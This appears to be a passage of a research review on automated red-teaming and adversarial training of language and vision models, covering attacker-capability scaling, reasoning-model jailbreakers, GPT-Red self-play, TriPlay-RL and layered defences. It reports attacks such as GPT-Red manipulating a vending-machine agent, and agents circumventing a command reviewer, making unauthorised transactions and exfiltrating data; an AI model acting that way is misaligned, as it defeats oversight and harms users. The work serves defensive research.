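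MAMJ's two stages of training raised its attacker's ASR on GPT-4o from 35.4 to 82 percent, an increase of 2.12 in logits. By the formula, an untrained attacker would need to close a gap of 2.12/1.73 = 1.22 to gain as much, which is like raising its MMLU-Pro score from 50 to 77 percent. The comparison is loose, because the formula comes from text attacks on other requests. Even so, a developer who used benchmark scores to identify dangerous attackers would have missed this one.

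### Reasoning models as attackers

A reasoning model can plan an attack in its chain of thought without showing the plan to the target. Hagendorff and colleagues tested whether this ability makes elaborate attack software unnecessary. They gave each of four reasoning models a single set of instructions and a harmful request to pursue, then let it talk to a target for ten turns without human intervention. The four attackers faced nine targets on 70 requests, and three judge models graded the answers from 0 to 5.

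The headline attack success rate, also reported in the version published in *Nature Communications* in February 2026, is 97.14 percent "across all model combinations". A request counted as a success if any of the 36 pairings produced an answer with the top grade, and all but two requests met that standard. The figure is therefore not the success rate of a typical attacker. If every pairing had an independent 10 percent chance of success on every request, at least one would succeed on about 98 percent of requests (1 − 0.9³⁶).

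The rates for individual attackers are more useful, though each still appears to combine results from nine targets. DeepSeek-R1 reached 90 percent, Grok 3 Mini 87 percent, Gemini 2.5 Flash 71 percent and Qwen3 235B 13 percent. Qwen3's low rate came mainly from its confused behaviour, so it is weak evidence about the model's general ability. Once an attack had worked, DeepSeek-R1 sometimes recognised the jailbreak, cited safety concerns and withdrew, Gemini often thanked the target and asked nothing more, and Grok 3 Mini kept asking for further detail.

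The attackers made a difference. When the researchers sent the 70 requests directly to the targets, DeepSeek-V3 gave the most top-graded answers, but for only 4.3 percent of the requests. In conversation with the four attackers, it gave at least one such answer for 90 percent of the requests.

| Target | Requests with a top-graded answer |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 90.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71.4% |
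| Qwen3 30B | 71.4% |
| GPT-4o | 61.4% |
| o4-mini | 34.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 32.9% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 2.9% |

These rates don't follow the models' release order or general ability. Llama 3.1 70B, from 2024, was more robust than Gemini 2.5 Flash, a reasoning model from 2025. The most and least resistant targets are both large general-purpose models, and their rates differ by 87 points.

Hagendorff and colleagues conclude that there is an "alignment regression", in which each generation of reasoning models is better than the last at breaking other models' safety training. Their experiment is weak evidence for such a trend. It had no attackers without reasoning and no series of older and newer attackers, so it can't show how success changes as reasoning improves. The attackers' persuasive strategies also came mostly from a list in their instructions, and the researchers saw little creativity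 beyond that. The experiment does show that in 2025 several ordinary commercial or open models could carry out a whole attack from one set of instructions, without special training.

Gemini 2.5 Flash was both an attacker and a target, so one of the 36 pairings was a self-attack. The main results combine this pairing with the other 35.

### When a more capable VLM is easier to attack

An image-based attack works only if the target model can interpret it. More capable VLMs can interpret more of these attacks, so greater capability can make a model easier to attack as well as harder.

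A simple model treats success as the chance that the target can read the attack, multiplied by the chance that it complies after reading it:

| Target | Reads the attack | Complies if it reads it | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 10% | 90% | 9% |
| Stronger | 95% | 50% | 48% |
| Stronger, with better safety training | 99% | 10% | 10% |

The numbers are invented, but Li and colleagues found both trends in their experiments. MML, the fixed attack that uses hard-to-decipher pictures, worked almost every time on GPT-4o and never on LLaVA-1.5. TreeTeaming did best on LLaVA-1.5, less well on GPT-4o and worst on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Someone who used only MML would have concluded that capability makes VLMs less safe, the opposite of what they would have concluded from TreeTeaming alone.

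TreeTeaming used the same attacker model against every target, so the capability gap shrinks as the target improves. The ASR mostly falls too, as the formula predicts. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o differ in safety training as well as in ability, so either could explain the difference in their ASRs.

VLJailbreakBench allows a better comparison because it tested two sizes of the same model, Llama 3.2 Vision. The easier attacks succeeded about half as often on the 90B version as on the 11B version, but the harder attacks, which refinement had already strengthened, succeeded almost equally often on both. However, these harder attacks couldn't adapt to either model.

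We know less about how VLM attacks improve as the attacker model becomes more capable. Giving TreeTeaming a stronger model to build its attacks helped against Qwen3-VL-235B but made little difference against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so a single slope is unlikely to describe both. To fit a curve for VLMs like the one Panfilov and colleagues fitted, researchers would need to test many attackers and targets, measure each target's vision and general ability, and use the same image generator throughout.

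### Newer targets and human attackers

Human skill doesn't rise with each model release, so if only the capability gap mattered, people would find each generation harder to break. Two public competitions with human attackers give only limited support to this prediction.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) analysed attacks on AI agents and found some tendency for more capable models to be less vulnerable, but little or no consistent relationship when comparing individual models. GPT-4.5, which the researchers describe as an order of magnitude larger than GPT-4o, did better on capability benchmarks but was not correspondingly more robust. Robustness had a similar relationship to release date, and models with reasoning abilities weren't reliably more robust than models without them.

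*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a later competition in which 464 people made more than 271,000 attempts to hide instructions in material that agents would read. An attack succeeded only if the agent took a harmful action and concealed it from the user. Participants succeeded 8,648 times, or in about 3 percent of attempts. Some attacks succeeded against each of the 13 models, at rates ranging from 0.5 to 8.5 percent. The researchers found that a model's robustness depended more on its family and training method than on its capability.

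Participants made 584 attempts each on average. At a success rate of 0.5 percent, someone who made that many independent attempts against the most robust model would have a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once. The true chance is probably lower, because one person's attempts tend to repeat the same ideas. Participants could also see the agent's whole conversation, which most real attackers can't.

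Attacks that worked on the most robust models also worked on other models 44 to 81 percent of the time, whereas attacks on vulnerable models rarely worked on more robust ones. This is a reason to let a robust model attack itself even if it seldom succeeds, since the few attacks it finds may also work on many less robust models. The difference also makes *IDEATOR*'s transfer results look less general. MiniGPT-4's attacks worked on three stricter models, but all three were research models with weak safety training by 2026 standards.

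A test without attackers had a similar result. *AgentPerturb* (2026) disturbed agents' interactions in controlled ways and measured what share of its normal score each agent lost, so a drop from 80 to 60 and a drop from 40 to 30 both count as a 25 percent loss. More capable models tended to lose less, but the link was weak and not statistically significant. With only ten models, a rank correlation would have to reach about 0.65 to be significant, so the test cannot rule out a moderate relationship. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Flash were one point apart on an index of general capability, yet their losses on one benchmark differed more than tenfold. This difference is a good reason to test a model directly instead of estimating its robustness from its capability.

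A low ASR doesn't always mean that the target resisted, either. In *INFUSE* (2026), a prompt-injection benchmark of 19 models, the average ASR was 19.6 percent when scored by a judge model and 15.4 percent when scored by fixed rules. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had an ASR of only 3.2 percent, but *INFUSE* warns against reading this as robustness, because a spending limit cut the model's runs short and they may have ended before it reached the hidden instructions.

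### Capability, willingness, budget and resistance

An attack can fail because the attacker lacked the skill, was unwilling, or ran out of attempts, or because the target was hard to break by any method. Only some experiments can distinguish these causes.

The evidence is strongest for the effect of attacker capability. Panfilov and colleagues removed the attackers' safety training and compared many attackers on the same targets with the same number of attempts. But higher-scoring models also differ from lower-scoring ones in age, family and training data, so the study links general ability to success but doesn't prove that ability alone causes it.

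The same study controls for willingness but doesn't measure it. A researcher would have to run each attacker with and without its safety training to find out how many successes refusal prevents. The experiment by Hagendorff and colleagues doesn't separate willingness from skill, because its attackers still had whatever safety training their developers gave them. Qwen3's 13 percent and DeepSeek-R1's withdrawals both lower the measured success without showing what those models could do.

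*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, by Howe, Mckenzie and Hollinsworth, provides the clearest evidence on the query budget outside the earlier comparisons of repeated attempts. The ASR rose smoothly as attacks used more computing power, both on undefended models and on models trained to resist attacks. In every model they studied, attackers gained more from extra computing power than defenders gained from extra training, but the researchers think that training larger models to resist attacks might give defenders the advantage in the long run.

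Target robustness is the hardest to isolate, because developers usually change a model's ability and its safety training in the same release. The competitions come close by setting people with similar skills against many targets. Their results, like those for the early Llama models, suggest that safety training matters more than capability. ASR falls as targets become more capable in both Panfilov and colleagues' grid and the TreeTeaming results, but this may partly reflect better safety training in newer models. Giving models of different sizes identical safety training and testing them against the same attacker would separate the effects of capability and safety training.

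### What each success is worth

The ASR counts a useful answer and a confused one equally, as long as both are judged harmful. Some jailbreaks make a model less capable, and researchers call this loss the jailbreak tax. If a model answers 80 percent of exam questions correctly in normal use and 60 percent under a jailbreak, the tax is 20 percentage points.

*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) measured how much 28 jailbreaks reduced the performance of five models on five benchmarks. On four of the benchmarks, the loss shrank as the models became more capable. The most capable models lost almost nothing on tests of knowledge, but they still did worse on tests that needed a lot of reasoning. The researchers conclude that developers shouldn't count on jailbreaks to make a model's answers worse.

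Even if self-attack kept succeeding on 31 percent of requests in every generation, the consequences would grow, because each new model would have more knowledge and lose less of it when jailbroken.

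## Can the same loop make models more robust?

A developer can use successful attacks to train the next version of a model, a method called adversarial training. Suppose an attacker finds that a close-up of a lavender flower, paired with a narrow question, gets the VLM to write "purple". The developer sends the same picture and question to the VLM many times during training and rewards answers that avoid the word.

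An agent's training example also has to include the user's task. If a hidden line on the gardening website made the agent write "purple", the developer can restart the agent from when it reads the page and reward it only if it ignores the line and still finishes the summary. If it didn't have to finish the summary, the agent could score perfectly by never reading websites.

### Why a fixed set of attacks isn't enough

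Let *ψ* be the target's weights, *q* a goal, *x* an attack and *L* the harm in the target's response. Training on a saved set of attacks lowers the average of *L* over that set. The developer's real aim is to lower the harm from the worst attack that anyone could find for each goal:

min over *ψ* of E[max over *x* of *L*(*ψ*, *q*, *x*)]

The worst attack changes whenever *ψ* changes, so training the "purple" models of Kim and colleagues on attack strings protected them only until the next search for attacks.

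Nobody can search every possible picture and text, so developers run an attacker and treat its best attack as an estimate of the worst possible one. Wallace and colleagues argue that a model trained only on attacks from people, prompted models and real incidents can quickly overfit to the patterns in those attacks.

To test the alternative, they trained a smaller GPT-5 model against three kinds of attacker: a language model with fixed weights, a fixed model that could also query the defender and refine its attacks, and an attacker that kept learning during the run. The defender's resistance to new direct prompt injections improved fastest, and ended highest, when it was trained against the attacker that kept learning.

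### How GPT-Red's training worked

In self-play, an attacker and a defender train against each other, and each supplies the other's training data. Wallace and colleagues started GPT-Red from the weights of GPT-5.5 and trained it alongside a varied group of defenders. Each round had five steps:

1. The software picked a task, a defender, a place for the attack (such as the body of an email) and a goal for GPT-Red.
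2. GPT-Red drafted an attack, tried it on the defender, revised it and submitted a final version.
3. Automatic checks looked for rule-breaking. An invalid attack earned nothing.
4. The software inserted the attack, and the defender carried on with its task from that point.
5. GPT-Red earned a reward if the attack achieved its goal, and the defender earned one for resisting and completing the task. Reinforcement learning then updated both models.

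The software discarded the trial queries from step 2, so GPT-Red paid no penalty for bad drafts.

The validity checks kept GPT-Red's attacks close to what a real outsider could do. GPT-Red could change one tool response or a few unimportant files, but not the user's own instruction file. Some tasks also limited the length or format of the attack. Without such rules, GPT-Red could have succeeded by doing things no outsider can do, and the defenders would have learned to resist attacks that never happen.

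Jailbreaks needed different rewards and checks because they don't interrupt a task that the defender should complete. A model scored how close the defender's answer came to the most harmful possible answer. GPT-Red was trained to raise that score, and the defender was trained to lower it. One filter rejected attacks that already contained the forbidden material and asked only for a superficial change, such as a translation, since the user would learn nothing new from the answer. Another rejected attacks that didn't resemble a plausible conversation.

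The training used roughly as much computing power as the reinforcement-learning stage of a recent GPT-5 product. Wallace and colleagues mixed in ordinary tasks so GPT-Red would keep skills such as following instructions.

### Why one defender led to one style of attack

In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. The red model of Perez and colleagues had the same problem.

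A made-up example shows why more defenders help. Suppose there are three styles of attack, and each of three defenders is weak against a different one. An attack succeeds 90 percent of the time if it matches the defender's weakness and 10 percent of the time otherwise. An attacker that faces only the first defender can win 90 percent of its rounds with one style, so it gains nothing by learning another. If it faces all three equally often, using that one style wins only about (90 + 10 + 10)/3 = 37 percent of rounds. An attacker that first probes the defender and then picks the matching style still wins 90 percent.

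A single defender that keeps learning should, in principle, also force the attacker to change styles, but in practice it didn't do so reliably enough. Training against a defender with fixed weights was even worse, producing attackers that did well against that defender but worse against others, and that were more likely to repeat themselves.

Wallace and colleagues then trained an attacker against nine defenders with fixed weights and tried each successful attack on the other eight. The attacks didn't always transfer, which suggests that the attacker had learned to adapt to each defender.

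### How good an attacker GPT-Red became

OpenAI recreated the scenarios of a 2025 prompt-injection competition, none of which GPT-Red had trained on. According to OpenAI's announcement, GPT-Red succeeded on 84 percent of them against GPT-5.1, compared with 13 percent for people.

Part of that lead comes from the refinement loop and part from the training. GPT-5.5, with no special training, did about as well as people when it had to submit a single attack without testing it. It did much better when it could query the target first, and GPT-Red did better still. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red doesn't consider.

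The training mattered most on hard problems. In ten tests of stealing data from a coding agent, GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 made similar progress on the easy ones, and then GPT-5.5 stalled while GPT-Red kept finding successful attacks.

GPT-Red also attacked an Andon Labs AI agent that ran a working vending machine in OpenAI's office. It practised on a simulation and then got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order.

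### How robust GPT-5.6 became

OpenAI then used GPT-Red to generate prompt injections for training GPT-5.6. GPT-Red itself had trained only against defender models up to GPT-5.5.

| Test of GPT-5.6 | Attacks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Direct injections | Written by GPT-Red | 0.05% succeeded |
| Held-out injection exercise | GPT-Red could query GPT-5.6 and revise | Under 4% of attempts succeeded |
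| Harder held-out attacks | Strong attacks and kinds of task left out of training | Model resisted from over 50% to 89% |
| Human attacks | Replayed from the 2025 competition | None succeeded, after correction of one grading error |

The results range from almost perfect to little better than half because the tests differ in difficulty. For part of the harder test, Wallace and colleagues ranked GPT-Red's saved attacks by how often they had worked on a defender, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. They also held back one dataset from each area, such as web search, and all of agentic coding. In the worst category, nearly half of the attacks may still have worked, though some apparent failures come from ambiguous tasks or grading errors. These attacks were selected for their strength, so the figures don't estimate how often an ordinary attack would succeed.

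The held-out injection exercise is the most relevant to refinement, since GPT-Red could adapt to GPT-5.6's responses. But the 4 percent success rate is an average over attempts, so it isn't directly comparable to the 84 percent for GPT-5.1, which OpenAI describes as a share of scenarios. If every attempt had an independent 4 percent chance, an attacker with 20 attempts would succeed at least once in 56 percent of scenarios. Real attempts are less independent, and the successes may cluster in a few weak scenarios. The exercise also left out the real product's filters and monitoring, so an attacker outside OpenAI would probably do worse.

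One large improvement was against a new class of direct injection that an early version of GPT-Red discovered. On a benchmark of these attacks, the defender's success rate rose from 5.2 percent for GPT-5.1 to 95.9 percent for GPT-5.6. But the attacks came from the same line of research as the training data, so this was the easiest kind of progress to make.

### Over-refusal and images

A model can easily look robust by refusing more requests. OpenAI acknowledges this in its announcement and says it tested GPT-5.6 for general ability and for over-refusal, which means turning down legitimate requests. It reports that normal capabilities were unaffected, but neither the announcement nor the text of the paper gives an over-refusal rate. Without one, it is hard to judge how much usefulness the model lost in becoming more robust.

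The paper's text gives no separate success rate for image attacks either. GPT-Red had relatively little training on images, and refusals learned from text often don't carry over to images, so the results for GPT-5.6 are weak evidence of how well it would resist a prompt injection in a banner advertisement.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released that September, includes tests of forbidden requests that combine text and images. Astra generally gave safe responses more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, the main GPT-5.6 model. It did worse on hateful content, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. These tests check whether the model recognises a harmful combination, but a model that passes them could still fail against an attacker that revises its pictures. The card also reports that Astra handles harmful requests more safely than its predecessor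 while refusing fewer harmless ones.

### The attacker moves second

The main objection to results like these is that a defence can look strong until somebody designs an attack for it. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of them. The developer has to commit to a defence first, and the attacker can then study it for as long as they like.

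The exercise tested GPT-5.6 against GPT-Red, whose attacks it had trained on. GPT-Red could revise its attacks during the exercise, which makes this a much better test than replaying old attacks. But GPT-Red's weights had not changed since before GPT-5.6 existed.

In Wallace and colleagues' training runs, the attacker's success rate dipped each time the defender learned to resist a strategy, and the attacker then moved on to a new one. When they saved both models at several stages, later attackers were almost always better than earlier ones against every saved defender. This suggests that the same defender would look less robust if its attacker trained for longer. OpenAI could address the objection directly by freezing GPT-5.6, continuing to train GPT-Red against it, and reporting how the success rate changes.

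Wallace and colleagues write that robustness "remains far from solved", and they plan to keep training both the attacker and the model. A more robust model gives the next attacker a harder opponent, which makes the attacker stronger and its attacks better training data. OpenAI also keeps GPT-Red private, continues to use human and outside testers, and adds safeguards around the model. This approach accepts that a determined attacker may beat the model without those safeguards, and it relies on OpenAI finding attacks sooner than outsiders do.

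### What happened with later models

By OpenAI's own measures, the plan has mostly worked so far. GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79 percent of indirect injection queries, up from 96.23 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, so failures became about 18 times rarer. An attacker who keeps trying could still get through. If each query independently had a 0.21 percent chance of success, at least one in 100 would succeed 19 percent of the time. At the older model's 3.77 percent failure rate, that figure would be 98 percent.

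OpenAI also tried to make the tests less familiar to Astra. Half the prompts in its fixed set of jailbreaks came from an attacker that had supplied no training data. In another test, held-out attackers could adapt over several turns of conversation, and Astra passed only if it gave no unsafe help in any of the allowed attempts. Astra did better than earlier models on both tests. These tests come closer to addressing Nasr and colleagues' criticism, although the attackers had not trained against Astra.

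An outside company, Gray Swan, tested Astra on 1,810 selected prompt injections from its public competitions, covering coding, tool use and computer use. The estimated chance that at least one of 15 attack attempts would succeed was 8.5 percent, down from 27 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The attacks dated from the first months of 2026, before Astra's release, so the test measures resistance to known attacks. The results also combine text-based agents with agents that operate a computer, so they don't isolate the effect of images.

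Most ChatGPT users don't get the most robust model. According to 鲍's *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*, a Chinese news report on the October 2026 launch, OpenAI gave paying users GPT-6 Sol and free users GPT-6 Luna. On indirect injections, GPT-6 Sol scored 97.13 percent and Luna scored 95.80 percent. If the test was the same as Astra's, Luna failed 20 times as often as Astra and slightly more often than GPT-5.6 Sol.

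Robustness can also fall between releases. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on the system card for OpenAI's November models, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that the company saw jailbreak resistance get worse and partly fixed the problem by adjusting the models' refusal boundaries for high-risk requests. A model can lose some of the resistance it learned in an earlier round of training, which is a good reason to keep old attacks and rerun them on every release.

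### Self-play within one model family

GPT-Red needed a company's resources. *TriPlay-RL* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tried self-play on a much smaller scale. Its attacker, defender and judge all start from Qwen3 models with 4, 8 or 14 billion parameters, and each phase trains one role while the other two stay fixed. The system handles only text.

The judge learns too, so that the attacker can't keep exploiting the same mistakes by the judge. The judge's training labels come from majority votes among several other models, so the system doesn't learn entirely from its own outputs. The attacker also trains against Llama and ChatGLM models, for much the same reason that GPT-Red had a group of defenders.

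Repetition costs the attacker reward. For an attack with similarity *x* to earlier successful ones, the penalty is based on:

*y* = *e*^(*kx*) − 1, with *k* = ln(11/6)

A similarity of 0.5 gives 0.35 and a similarity of 1 gives 0.83, so the penalty grows faster than the similarity does.

The defender earns −1 for an unsafe answer, 0 for a bare refusal and 1 for a safe answer that offers some help. If it tries to help and the answer is safe with probability *p*, it averages *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1, which is better than refusing whenever *p* is above 50 percent. These rewards discourage over-refusal, but they also favor answering when the chance of an unsafe answer is almost 50 percent, which is too high for dangerous subjects. Raising the penalty to −9 would move the break-even point to 90 percent.

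| Qwen3-14B as defender | Before | After self-play |
|---|---|---|
| ASR on JailBreakBench | 31.5% | 4.6% |
| ASR on AIR-Bench 2024 | 13.9% | 4.4% |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 55.9 | 56.2 |
| Science questions (GPQA) | 64.3 | 64.9 |
| Mathematics (AIME 2025) | 71.7 | 71.6 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 86.7 | 85.7 |

The safety gains are large and the other scores barely moved, although the 4-billion-parameter model lost about two points in mathematics. However, none of the four ability tests measures how often the models refuse harmless requests. The attacks in the two safety benchmarks are also fixed, so Nasr and colleagues' objection applies here too.

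The attacker improved at the same time. The ASR of the 14-billion-parameter version rose from 21.8 to 67.8 percent against the original Qwen3-8B, and from 13 to 32 percent against a version of that model trained on DeepSeek's reasoning. Tan and colleagues show that models from one family can improve in opposing roles without a frontier lab's budget. It is harder to tell whether models in both roles also miss the same attacks. An attack that no Qwen model generates never enters the training data, and the outside targets and labelling models can only partly make up for that.

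### Fewer queries and less feedback

A developer can also defend a model by restricting the attempts and information that a refinement loop needs. In *IDEATOR*'s main test, a limit of one query per goal would have prevented about half of the attacker's successes.

Attackers can get around a limit by opening more accounts, or by developing the attack on another model and transferring it. In the vending machine example, GPT-Red practised in a simulation, so a limit on messages to the real agent wouldn't have affected the search.

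OpenAI uses a softer version of this defence, in which Astra applies a stricter refusal boundary to users flagged as potentially high risk. An attacker who keeps trying may therefore be refused more often than at the start. People with legitimate reasons to ask about security or biology may also have ordinary questions refused if the system flags them by mistake.

Feedback is harder to limit, because a product has to give its users some reply. GPT-Red sometimes received a full record of the defender's actions, and often the probability of each token, but a developer can hide both. Uniform refusals, like those He and colleagues noticed in OpenAI's gpt-oss models, may give an attacker very little information. Zhao and colleagues' decoy replies go further by giving the attacker false information, though they worked much better against some attacks than others.

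An uninformative refusal is also less useful to an honest user, who can't tell whether to rephrase the question or give up. TriPlay-RL rewards a safe explanation more than a bare refusal. That probably makes a better product, but the explanation may also help a critic work out why an attack failed.

### Checks on images and answers

Image generators can block attack images. OpenAI's ChatGPT Images 2.0 checks the written request before drawing begins, any picture the user supplies, and the finished picture before the user sees it. These checks can obstruct an attacker that relies on the product, but not one with its own generator. *IDEATOR* used Stable Diffusion, which anyone can download.

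Filtering the VLM's input images has a different weakness, because the lavender photograph looks harmless without the question. A filter on the VLM's answers doesn't have to detect the attack itself. In Cui and colleagues' tests on GPT-4o, two such filters lowered MAMJ's success rate by 18 and 28 percentage points, which is useful, but most attacks still worked.

Developers therefore combine layers of defense. OpenAI reports that, in its tests of jailbreaks for cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, up from 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Adding a filter that catches 80 percent of attacks would cut the remaining 8.5 percent to 1.7 percent if the filter and the model failed independently, but an attack that gets past one may well get past the other.

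Layers of safeguards can also hide each other's failures. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an outside test of how the model responded to requests for help evading biological screening. An early version with its biological filters switched off rarely refused. Every version with the full production safeguards refused every time, so a tester who saw only the finished product would have missed the problem. After SecureBio reported it, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request even without the filters.

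These defences use a lot of computing power. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI used more than 700,000 Nvidia A100-equivalent GPU-hours on automated searches for universal jailbreaks. A single A100 would need about 80 years to do the same work. With Astra, the company also began monitoring all external use of the model with tools for signs of misbehaviour, which it says takes significant computing power.

### Restricting what an agent can do

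An agent that follows a hidden instruction can only do as much damage as its permissions allow. One simple restriction is to make the agent ask for confirmation before it takes a consequential step. OpenAI tested this policy in simulated workplaces, where agents had to complete tasks with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions.

| Share of runs with the outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
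|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any misaligned outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data exfiltration | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |

The policy more than halved the older model's overall rate and cut its unauthorised transactions by four fifths. Astra already had fewer problems, and the policy made little difference except to transactions. The test measured mistakes in difficult situations rather than resistance to prompt injection, so the benefit under attack could be larger or smaller. Each confirmation also interrupts users, who may stop reading the requests if they have to approve everything.

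The policy is only an instruction to the model, so a good prompt injection might cause the agent to ignore it. A control outside the model is harder to bypass this way. OpenAI's coding tool Codex has a feature called Auto-review, in which a second model examines certain commands and blocks the unsafe ones. When OpenAI tested how agents responded to a denial, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around it in 5 percent of runs at its highest reasoning setting. Most of these attempts repeated a similar command, but in 0.3 percent of runs the agent exploited gaps in a badly configured reviewer. Astra made no such attempts.

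The simplest outside control is a fixed limit in the software that carries out the agent's actions. The vending machine had a minimum price of 50 cents, and GPT-Red's goal was to reach it. A higher minimum would have reduced the loss without improving the model, but it would also have kept the agent from holding a genuine clearance sale.
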